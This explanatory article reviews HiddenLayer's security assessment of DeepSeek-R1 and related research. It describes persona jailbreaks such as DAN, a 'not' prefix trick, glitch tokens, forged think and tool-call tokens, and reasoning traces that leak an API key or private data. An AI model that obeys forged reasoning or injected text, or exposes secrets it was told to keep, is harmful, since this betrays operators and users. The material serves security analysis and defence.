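# HiddenLayer's 2025 Security Assessment of DeepSeek-R1

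## What HiddenLayer tested, and where the model came from

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek published it with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Its release made the US stock market plummet, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025). On 29 January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the same amount of output from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $60.

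The next day HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, published *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), an early outside assessment of R1. It advised against using the model in any production environment, even on a company's own hardware, until security specialists had examined it further, but encouraged researchers to study it under controlled conditions. The nine authors were Jason Martin, Kevin Stangl, Tom Bonner, Megan David, Kieran Evans, Jack Parker, Travis Smith, Ryan Tracey and Kenneth Yeung.

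HiddenLayer tested the model partly with its own software. It used AutoRT, an automated attack suite, to run prepared attacks, and ShadowGenes, a tool for tracing a model's family, to find familiar patterns in the model's structure. The rest of the testing was manual. HiddenLayer published the AutoRT results as a table of attack types that succeeded, without the number of attempts, and most of the manual results as screenshots. The report therefore shows that certain things can happen but gives no rate for any of them, and HiddenLayer called the research preliminary. The report ends by recommending HiddenLayer's own products, including the automated attack suite. The company gains when models seem to need attack testing, though that doesn't make the screenshots wrong.

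R1's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text it writes between "think" tags before its answer. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator, such as a bank running a chatbot, places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. The model receives all this as one run of text, so developers use *control tokens* to mark who is speaking and where reasoning or a tool's result begins and ends.

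A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* is input text that a model follows as an instruction against the operator's intent, such as a command in a web page that the model is summarizing. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek made several *distilled models* by further training smaller models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on text that R1 generated. These models have "R1" in their names, although they are separate models from R1.

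### Five questions for anyone deploying the model

HiddenLayer built the report around five questions that it recommends asking about any new open-weight model. In short, with its answers for R1:

1. Will the model compromise the operator's infrastructure or data? There are two ways to run R1, and HiddenLayer saw risks in both.
2. Will it bring legal or reputational trouble? It might, because of doubts about the training data and because of political censorship. R1 refused to discuss the location of Tiananmen Square when the testers asked in English, but gave it when they asked in Chinese.
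3. Does it suit the application? The long reasoning costs money, and it may expose things that the operator wants to hide.
4. Can it withstand the attacks it will face? HiddenLayer found that it fell even to a two-year-old jailbreak.
5. Could it make the application unavailable? A harmless request for a program that decodes base64, a common text encoding, often sent the reasoning into a loop that ended in a timeout.

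A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its prompts to DeepSeek's servers. Martin and colleagues pointed to a privacy policy that lets DeepSeek keep information for as long as its services and other stated purposes require. They added that a denial-of-service attack had made the service unreliable soon after R1's release, and that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing millions of lines of chat history. These are problems with DeepSeek as a host and would apply to any model it served.

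Running the downloaded weights keeps the prompts in house but could expose the operator's machine to malicious code. The weights themselves came in the safetensors format, which has no known vulnerability that lets a data file run hidden code. Loading R1, however, required the operator to turn on a setting named trust_remote_code, which allows Python code from the model's repository to run on the operator's machine. HiddenLayer read the code in the official repository and found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that DeepSeek could change it at any moment and that other people's versions of R1 might contain anything. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already returned more than a thousand results.

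An operator can guard against later changes to the code by reviewing it once and pinning the download to the reviewed version. Each unofficial copy needs its own review. This is an ordinary risk of installing software from strangers, and it applies to every model that ships custom code, including R1.

### What the files and the graph can show

HiddenLayer also looked into R1's origins, starting with its files. DeepSeek had said that R1 uses the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024. HiddenLayer compared the two models' repositories using SHA256, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, and found three files whose fingerprints matched. Changing one character of a file changes its fingerprint, so the matching files are, for all practical purposes, identical.

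None of the three files contains any weights. The file configuration_deepseek.py sets the model's dimensions and options, modeling_deepseek.py defines its layers, and model.safetensors.index.json lists, for the loading program, which file holds each block of weights. The match therefore confirms that R1 and V3 share code and architecture, which is all that HiddenLayer concluded from it. It gives no information about training data, and it can't prove that R1's weights began as V3's, because two models that DeepSeek had trained separately on the same design could have the same three files.

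The account of how R1 was built from V3 comes from DeepSeek itself. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe starting from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had been through only pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text). They trained it on thousands of example conversations, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. After that, they fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on selected examples, and ran another round of reinforcement learning.

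The ShadowGenes result is even less relevant to the question. HiddenLayer ran the tool on a distilled model, built on Qwen2, that Microsoft planned to put on its Copilot+ PCs. ShadowGenes examines the computational graph, the network of mathematical operations that turns input into output, and it found patterns very similar to those in Llama, Phi3, Mistral and Orca. Further training on R1's text changes the numbers inside Qwen2 but not the order of its operations, so the graph is still Alibaba's design and would have looked much the same if R1 had never existed.

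Martin and colleagues included a screenshot of an R1 response naming OpenAI as its developer. They wrote that they had seen "multiple instances" suggesting that OpenAI data had gone into the model, but did not report how often this happened. They also noted that other people had seen R1 responses naming Microsoft as its creator.

### Why a model names the wrong maker

A language model has no record of how it was made. When asked who made it, it produces a likely continuation based on its training text and system prompt. If R1 answers "OpenAI", its training text probably included many passages in which an AI assistant says OpenAI made it. DeepSeek might have deliberately collected answers from OpenAI's models and trained on them, as OpenAI researchers suspected, according to press reports in January 2025. Or it might have picked up these passages by crawling the web, where people have posted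 a lot of text from ChatGPT since late 2022.

Both routes produce the same sentences, so the answer alone can't show which one was responsible. Models that copied nobody also seem to make this mistake fairly often, which makes it weaker evidence of copying. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 models 77 questions about identity, and 7 misidentified themselves in some way. They also collected earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro telling users in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin. In a later survey, *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. OpenAI was the most common wrong answer, and by then some models were naming DeepSeek.

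Li and colleagues went further and attributed the models' confusion to hallucination, meaning confident invention, rather than copying. They had compared the confused models' outputs, found clearly different word patterns, and inferred that none was someone else's model under a new label. This is convincing evidence against relabeling, the crudest suspicion, but much weaker evidence against distillation, since a model could train on a few hundred thousand ChatGPT answers and still write differently from ChatGPT overall.

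Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put R1 itself through a harsher test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They used a jailbreaking program, GPTFuzz, to repeatedly rewrite prompts about identity in search of versions that made a model contradict the facts about itself. Their "strict score" is the share of attempts in which the model falsely identified itself as another known model. The table gives this score for models fresh from pre-training ("base") and for models that developers had then tuned to act as assistants.

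| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not given | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not given | 0.29 |

Lee and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of distillation.

But web text in the training data explains the pattern at least as well as deliberate copying does. Developers who copy a chatbot's answers normally use them in fine-tuning, yet the base models, which are trained on little besides pre-training text, made the mistake far more often. Meta's base Llama 3.1 70B scored about as high as R1.

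Oddly, R1 still misidentified itself after fine-tuning, when the tuned Qwen and Llama models had mostly stopped doing so. Copied answers in the fine-tuning data would explain this, as would a developer putting little effort into teaching the model its own name. When Lee and colleagues counted only prompts without identity-related keywords, R1's score fell to 0.05 and V3's to 0.07, so most of the wrong answers apparently followed prompts that contained such keywords.

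### What DeepSeek has stated about its data

DeepSeek itself gave the web explanation in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces the passage. DeepSeek wrote that V3-Base's training data came only from plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text generated by models). But it had noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model might have acquired knowledge indirectly. It denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI's models during the cooldown, the last stretch of pre-training. Developers often use their best data in that phase, so it would be a natural place to add a stronger model's answers.

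DeepSeek has admitted that OpenAI data went into R1, so HiddenLayer's suspicion was literally correct. The dispute is over whether DeepSeek included the data intentionally and at which stage of training the data entered.

The passage covers only pre-training, not the fine-tuning data, which most shapes how a chatbot talks about itself. The same supplement lists about 800,000 fine-tuning examples for R1. Roughly 600,000 are reasoning examples, which DeepSeek sampled from an earlier stage of R1 and filtered for correct answers. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", meaning questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these examples from V3's fine-tuning set. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers in that set, and human annotators checked them.

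On this account, the model-written text in R1's fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek's own models, so the question becomes what V2.5 was trained on. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But a model doesn't learn its answer to "who made you?" from worked mathematics problems, so this denial doesn't cover the data most relevant to HiddenLayer's screenshot.

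Outside researchers found DeepSeek's denial plausible but could not check it, because the company has not published the data. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' replications suggest that DeepSeek's method works well enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek could still have used them. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* summarizes a critical review that faulted the paper for not disclosing its training data clearly.

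### Tests for copying, and Anthropic's accusation

Since then researchers have tried to detect distillation from a model's behavior. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take a text *y* that a possible teacher wrote in reply to a prompt *x*, and measure how well the suspected student *S* predicts it compared with an earlier model *R* from the same family:

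score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

Here ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is low when a model predicts the text well. A high score means that something between *R* and *S* made this teacher's text easier to predict. On seven models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's outputs, the method identified R1 from ten candidates every time.

When applied to R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call this a preliminary exploration, and there are good reasons to treat it as one. Their reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. R1 differs from it in many ways, including all of its reasoning training, which might by itself make R1 better at predicting the output of other reasoning models. The method also failed on the known cases when the team removed the teacher's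 reasoning traces and kept only the final answers, and OpenAI does not publish o1's full traces.

A resemblance test in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) has a similar weakness. It measures whether a model's writing most resembles that of the GPT, Claude or Gemini family. GPT was the closest match for 90.6% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model than R1, but it also came first for xAI's Grok-4.7 and four other open-weight models. Either many developers have trained on GPT's outputs, or GPT's style is now so common that a model can absorb it without anyone intending it.

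The most direct evidence against DeepSeek comes from the logs of a different provider, Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, and wrote that request metadata led it to specific researchers at the lab. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of text used to train reasoning models.

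If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was willing to train on a rival's outputs, which makes it somewhat more believable that R1's answers came from deliberate training on another model's outputs. But this is not evidence about R1 itself, which had come out thirteen months earlier. Anthropic did not link the traffic to R1's training, and Claude's answers would not teach a model to name OpenAI as its maker.

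## How old jailbreaks and forged control tokens worked

HiddenLayer's testers attacked R1 with prompts that had been public for about two years and were surprised by how well the prompts worked. They also forged R1's control tokens, so that their own text passed for the model's reasoning or a tool's result.

### Persona jailbreaks

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a prompt that tells a chatbot to play another chatbot that has no restrictions. Reddit users first wrote it in December 2022, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT Reddit users create DAN*, and kept revising it. Martin and colleagues got version 9.0 to work on R1. They also succeeded with EvilBot and STAN ("Strive to Avoid Norms"), which use the same trick, and published one screenshot for each.

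*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation for such attacks, which it calls "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. DAN gives the model many instructions for playing the character, and the model has been trained to follow instructions. It also includes an instruction to begin answers with the character's name. A refusal is an unlikely continuation of that opening, so the model tends to stay in character.

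Wei and colleagues tested simpler versions of these tricks on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model answered 22% of them when told to begin with an eager, compliant sentence, compared with 6% when told to begin with "Hello!". It answered 25% when told not to use common refusal phrases, and none when those rules were reversed. The wording mattered, since similarly structured prompts without the pressure to comply had little or no effect.

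R1's training seems to have allowed this conflict. The long version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on 66,000 questions for helpfulness, including role-playing questions, and 12,000 for harmlessness. Answers to the first set were scored for helpfulness and answers to the second for safety, so the role-playing answers in the first set got no separate safety score. If few of the safety questions involved role-play, R1 had little practice at refusing while in character.

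There is also evidence from the internal activity of other models that playing a character weakens refusals. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its normal assistant behavior from the characters it can play. They tested three models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful responses 65% to 88% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without it. Pushing the internal activity back toward the assistant end of this direction significantly reduced the harmful responses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports an internal feature that responds more strongly to persona jailbreaks than to other kinds. Neither experiment used R1, but playing a character probably weakens its refusals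 too.

### What a two-year-old prompt can show

By the time DeepSeek released R1, developers had plenty of old jailbreaks to train against. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them from public sites and chat groups. About 71% of the prompts they tested got the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 to answer fewer than 10% of forbidden questions. In January 2025, a developer could have downloaded DAN and trained a model to refuse it, so DAN's success against R1 suggests that DeepSeek had done little of this training or had done it badly.

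One working example is weak evidence of how badly DeepSeek-R1 was protected against old jailbreaks. OpenAI's protection was also easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. HiddenLayer wrote that the old techniques worked "quite effectively" but didn't report whether it had edited the prompts.

Blocking DAN wouldn't have proved much either. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Under a popular role-play prompt that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of 32 requests, Claude answered none of them, and it even refused a harmless request made inside the role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, Wei and colleagues found some other attack that worked on Claude. HiddenLayer later published Policy Puppetry, a newer technique that *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes as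 working on all major language models. DAN is best understood as a test of whether a developer has dealt with well-known attacks, and R1 failed it.

### The "not" trick

HiddenLayer also got past R1's refusals by putting the word "not" in front of prohibited content. It showed one success and didn't explain why the method worked. A plausible explanation is what Wei and colleagues call "mismatched generalization." A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand requests that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues' main example was a harmful request in base64, which GPT-4 could decode and sometimes answered.

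Putting "not" in front of a harmful request literally turns it into a request to avoid the harm. The request may then look different enough from the refusal examples to get through, while R1 still picks up the topic and writes about it, though this explanation is a guess. The broader problem of unfamiliar requests getting past refusal training has lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

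### Glitch tokens

A *glitch token* can make a model behave erratically, for example by producing random text, without any persuasion in the prompt. The usual explanation starts with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a collection of text, giving common strings a token of their own. If they then train the model on different text, some of those strings may hardly appear. Training adjusts the model's numbers for a token when that token appears, so a token that almost never appears keeps numbers that mean very little, and the rest of the network has not learned how to use them.

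A blogger had already searched DeepSeek's vocabulary for such tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes how the blogger filtered out most of the Chinese and broken characters from the 128,000 tokens, then asked V3 to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. V3 failed on "Nameeee" with a space in front, reading it variously as emoji, symbols or acronyms. Many of the other failures were words from Cebuano and other Philippine languages. The blogger guessed that some of the tokens were missing from the training text, perhaps because DeepSeek had built the tokenizer from a different dataset. Simon Willison's Weblog linked to the post on 26 January 2025, four days before HiddenLayer's report.

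HiddenLayer's single screenshot adds another instance. Martin and colleagues noted that glitch tokens sometimes make models repeat training data, but did not report R1 doing this. The example also does not set R1 apart from other models, since the paper that largemodels (2025) reposted as *Where Glitch Tokens Hide* found untrained tokens across major language models. More worryingly, according to the blogger's catalogue, R1 occasionally treated "Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning, which cut the reasoning short and left the model confused. This ordinary-looking string accidentally acted as a control token, an effect HiddenLayer produced deliberately.

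### How a chat becomes one sequence

A language model only continues text. Kenneth Yeung, one of the authors of HiddenLayer's R1 report, later explained how developers turn this into a conversation. According to Yeung (2026), in *Inside the Prompt*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before any training as an assistant, tries to complete the text when someone types "Hello!" instead of replying. Developers get replies by training the model on many conversations in a fixed format. With R1, a chat goes roughly like this:

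1. The software converts the text of each message into ordinary tokens, each of which has a number.
2. It adds control tokens to mark where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. These have numbers of their own, usually outside the range for ordinary text.
3. It joins everything into one sequence, starting with the system prompt if there is one, and ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
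4. R1 continues the sequence. It writes its reasoning between the think tags, then its answer, then a marker that ends the turn.
5. If an application uses tools, the software also inserts each tool's result between tool markers, and the model continues from there.

The model has no separate record of who wrote what. If a user types the exact spelling of a control token and the software converts it into the real one, the resulting sequence is identical to one where the software added the token itself. Yeung gives an example from GPT-4o's tokenizer. The header that opens a system message becomes three tokens, two of them control tokens, when special tokens are enabled, and thirteen ordinary tokens when they are disabled.

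*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares language models to AT&T's phone network in the 1960s. Callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change its tones, but it could not fix the general problem while data and control shared a channel.

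### Forged reasoning and a faked tool result

HiddenLayer gave two harmless demonstrations. In the first, the testers put fake reasoning inside think tags in their own input, including an instruction to output a particular sentence. They added the markers that normally separate the user's messages from the assistant's, so that R1 would treat the fake reasoning as its own earlier output. R1 then produced the sentence "The sky isn't blue."

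The second demonstration used the markers for tool calls. The testers inserted a fake exchange in which a tool returned the result "The earth is flat," and R1 repeated it. R1 did not have to call a tool because the forged text already contained both the call and its result.

Neither sentence is dangerous, and a user can often get a chatbot to write that the earth is flat by asking it to repeat the words. The demonstrations matter because a stranger could put fake reasoning in a web page or email that R1 is summarizing and change what the user sees. HiddenLayer did not show this kind of attack on R1. It also did not report trying the same text without the markers, so we can't tell from the screenshots how much of the effect came from the markers rather than the instructions between them.

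The tool demonstration seems odd because Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. Its tokenizer nevertheless has tool-call tokens, perhaps because DeepSeek reused a vocabulary it had designed for several models. An operator who has never connected a tool to R1 may therefore still be exposed to faked tool results, but can block all the tool markers without losing any functionality.

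### Whether first-person reasoning carries more weight

Martin and colleagues suggested that R1 often gives extra weight to first-person instructions inside think tags, which makes for "much stronger prompts". They did not measure this, but R1's training makes it plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that human annotators rewrote some reasoning traces in a natural, conversational style for the example conversations that began this training. A language model then rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning in the first person because users found it more engaging. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without these examples, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun.

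DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between think tags, so R1's training included many examples of first-person text inside those tags followed by an answer that agreed with it. Forged reasoning in the same form should therefore make R1 more likely to give an answer that agrees with the forgery.

A later experiment tested the effect of writing style separately from that of the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrote fake reasoning in a target model's own style and put it in an ordinary user message after a harmful request. They tried this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, including two with open weights. The models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests when these were sent plain or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more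 than 80%.

The quality of the argument in the forged text made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as allowing help with a drug recipe because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. Style had a much larger effect. When the team reworded the forgeries so that they kept the argument but no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

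Ye and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it was treating a piece of text as its own reasoning. In one conversation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, genuine reasoning scored 85% on this measure. It scored 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% when tags labeled the whole conversation as the user's. So the style was enough for the model to treat the text as its own reasoning, even when a tag contradicted it.

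This supports half of HiddenLayer's suggestion. Text that resembles a model's reasoning gains influence, at least in these models, but the think tags may matter less than HiddenLayer supposed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of first-person wording, because the rewording removed many stylistic features at once. R1 was not attacked, so how much its tags add is still unknown.

### Keeping markers out of user text

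The basic defense is to prevent anything a user types from becoming a control token. The software can strip the markers out or *escape* them, which means converting them so they count as ordinary characters. Tokenizing each message separately and adding the real markers afterward, as in the steps above, has the same effect. An application should treat web pages, emails and tool results the same way, since attackers can write in those too.

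*MetaBreak* (2025) reports that online platforms commonly wrap a user's prompt in their own template, and that two earlier special-token attacks worked less well on these platforms than expected. The paper then presents stronger attacks, some of which use inserted markers to hide sensitive words from a separate moderation program. Services should therefore remove markers before moderation as well as before the text reaches the model. HiddenLayer doesn't specify what template or filtering was applied to its testers' prompts, so its forged tokens may not work on every service that offers R1.

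Some providers also restrict what developers can submit. Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro reports that, as of Claude 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets developers write the opening of the model's reply. No provider can impose that restriction on someone running R1's downloaded weights, because that person controls the entire sequence. Filtering protects an application from its users and from outside text, but the person running the model can bypass it.

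Escaping control tokens also leaves a weaker version of the attack possible. Yeung notes that many models still recognize a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens, and may even respond to invented markers that look official. The forgeries in Ye and colleagues' experiment needed no markers at all. Operators should still escape control tokens, because doing so is easy and prevents the most exact forgery, but they also need limits outside the model, such as restricted permissions and human approval for risky actions.

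### The automated results

HiddenLayer sorted the successful AutoRT attacks on R1 into six of the ten categories in the 2024 list of major risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. HiddenLayer named the exploits but didn't describe them, so the last column gives the usual meaning of each term.

| OWASP category | Successful exploits listed | Usual meaning |
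|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | System prompt leakage, task redirection | Revealing the operator's instructions; doing a different job from the assigned one |
| Insecure output handling | XSS, CSRF generation, PII | Writing code that runs in a visitor's browser or sends requests in the visitor's name; outputting personal information |
| Model denial of service | Token consumption, denial of wallet | Generating excessive text; running up the operator's bill |
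| Sensitive information disclosure | PII leakage | Revealing personal information |
| Excess agency | Database / SQL injection | Producing harmful database commands |
| Overreliance | Gaslighting | Giving false statements that a user may trust |

The table gives no attempt counts or success rates, so an exploit that worked once in a thousand tries would get the same entry as one that worked every time. It also gives no settings and no results for a comparison model. HiddenLayer didn't report results for the other four OWASP categories, which are training data poisoning, supply chain weaknesses, insecure plugins and model theft. Most of these are hard to test by sending prompts, so their absence doesn't mean that R1 passed.

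Several entries depend on the application as much as on the model. Browser code written by R1 does harm only if a website runs it without checking, and a destructive database command works only if a database accepts it. The table doesn't specify whether AutoRT attacked R1 inside a working application or only examined the text it produced. For an operator, the first would mean a compromised system, while the second would mean bad output that ordinary checks might catch.

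## What the visible reasoning can leak

HiddenLayer warned that R1's reasoning trace could reveal "sensitive prompts, internal logic, or even proprietary data used in training". Earlier chatbots usually showed only their answers, so a company that replaced one with R1 could start showing customers text it had never meant to publish. HiddenLayer gave no example of such a leak. It listed system prompt leakage among the successful AutoRT attacks, but classed it as prompt injection and did not report that the prompt came out through the reasoning.

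HiddenLayer published one example of a reasoning trace that contained more than the answer. When the testers asked about events at Tiananmen Square, R1 discussed them in its reasoning and then refused to answer. HiddenLayer presented this as censorship, and because the events are public history, the trace revealed no confidential information. But the example shows that a model can write about a forbidden subject in its reasoning and then refuse to discuss it in its answer.

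A reasoning trace can leak secrets that the operator or a user supplied, or harmful material that the answer leaves out. It can also give clues to what the model will refuse, which can help an attacker reword a rejected request.

### An API key in the reasoning

The clearest case of a leaked operator secret comes from Holmes and Gooderham's *Exploiting DeepSeek-R1*, which Trend Micro published on 4 March 2025. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter model. They gave it a system prompt containing an API key (a password-like string that lets a program use an online service) and told it not to disclose the key. Then they asked it a question that didn't mention the key.

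R1 searched its context for information that would help with the question and found the description of the online service. In its reasoning, it drafted a web request to fetch the answer and included the key, which the request needed to work. The final answer left the key out, as instructed, but anyone who could see the reasoning could have copied it.

This is good evidence that the leak HiddenLayer warned about can happen. Holmes and Gooderham had written the system prompt themselves, so they knew that R1 hadn't made up the key. But it is one example, and they didn't report how often R1 did this.

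HiddenLayer also attacked R1 with Garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA that sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts. Attacks aimed at stealing sensitive data or producing insecure output succeeded more often than attacks aimed at jailbreaks, toxic text, model theft or invented software packages. HiddenLayer blames the visible reasoning for this in the summary at the top of the article, but in the body it only suspects that the think tags played a part and writes that confirming this needs more research. It could have checked by scoring the same responses again without the reasoning.

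### Personal data in reasoning traces

A larger experiment suggests that R1 tends to ignore privacy instructions while it reasons. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested 13 models as personal assistants that held a user's private details. Each of the 4,160 prompts contained an invented profile, a situation such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about whether to share one detail, such as the user's age. The models had instructions to write placeholders like "name" in their reasoning instead of the real data.

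R1 used a placeholder in only 5% of its traces, which was the best result of the eight reasoning models. It wrote at least one piece of real private data in 49%. Its answers were far more discreet, and 95% of them revealed nothing that R1 should have withheld. (The figure for traces counts all private data, including details that R1 was allowed to share in its answer.)

Green and colleagues read 100 leaking traces from several models and attributed about three-quarters of the leaks to plain recall. When asked about the user's age, for example, a model wrote it down before considering whether to share it. Forcing three smaller reasoning models to think for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 raised the share of traces with private data by 12 percentage points. But the answers became about 10 points more private, apparently because the models reconsidered whether to share anything.

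In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) report higher numbers for a different kind of leak. They put invented personal data into prompts for six models, then asked for it either directly or with a demand for step-by-step reasoning. Demanding steps raised the average leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. For their "DeepSeek-R1 70B", a distilled Llama model, the rate rose from 37% to 77%. Since the prompts asked for the data and told the models to include the steps in their output, these figures measure how easily an attacker can extract personal data, not how often it appears in a trace unprompted.

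Later studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's answers more or less private. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that can piece together private facts from several tools. Turning on reasoning lowered the average leakage rate in four models' answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. *Loose Lips* (2026) tested conversations between agents and found that Qwen reasoning models generally leaked more than their non-reasoning versions, although one pair showed that reasoning alone didn't determine the result. The effect on answers probably depends on the task, but the trace is an additional risk either way. In the tool experiment, some private conclusions appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and one model, GLM-5.1, leaked in 89.8% of its traces and 82.7% of its answers.

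### Harmful content that the answer leaves out

DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for measuring how often models comply, and scored it on the percentage of safe responses. Without DeepSeek's outside filter, R1 scored 35.0 with its reasoning shown and 58.0 with it hidden. In roughly a quarter of cases, the answer passed but the reasoning contained something that failed, so hiding the reasoning raised the score by 23 points without making the model any safer.

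The gap was specific to HarmBench. On the other five safety benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the two scores were within about one point of each other, and on two of them R1 scored slightly higher with its reasoning shown. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which DeepSeek identified as a weak spot for R1. Some of the gap may come from R1 recalling lyrics in its reasoning but leaving them out of its answer, which is much less dangerous than revealing weapons instructions. DeepSeek did not publish the breakdown needed to check this.

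An academic study, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gap in the same direction. It used GPT-4o to judge R1's reasoning and final answers separately, and counted a text as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request. The table gives the percentage of safe texts.

| Benchmark | R1 answers | R1 reasoning | Distilled 70B answers | Distilled 70B reasoning |
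|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (requests that break regulations or company policies) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter (misuse of a tool that runs code) | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |

The reasoning was less safe than the answers in every case, but the answers had safety problems too. Only 7.4% of R1's answers to the cyberattack requests were safe, so hiding the reasoning would have prevented very little harm.

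Zhou and colleagues describe two ways the reasoning can be more harmful than the answer. Sometimes the model works on a harmful request before noticing the problem and refusing. When asked to infiltrate the United Nations' networks, for example, it suggested phishing emails and attacks through outside suppliers in its reasoning, then declined. In other cases the model notices the danger early and looks for a safer response, but mentions some relevant information along the way. The team considers the first pattern more serious. But the suggestions in the United Nations example are common knowledge, and a yes-or-no safety score counts them the same as a detailed plan.

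A study led by Zhiyuan Xu at the University of Bristol found the same trade-off. The university's *New AI app DeepSeek poses ‘severe’ safety risk, according to new research* reports that models which reason step by step refuse harmful requests more often than other models, but their visible reasoning can expose harmful information that a conventional model might not reveal.

### When a leaked system prompt is real

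A model asked for its hidden instructions may invent some. Its training data includes many system prompts, so it can write a plausible one, just as it can name a plausible maker. Reports of leaked prompts, including HiddenLayer's table entry, are therefore hard to assess.

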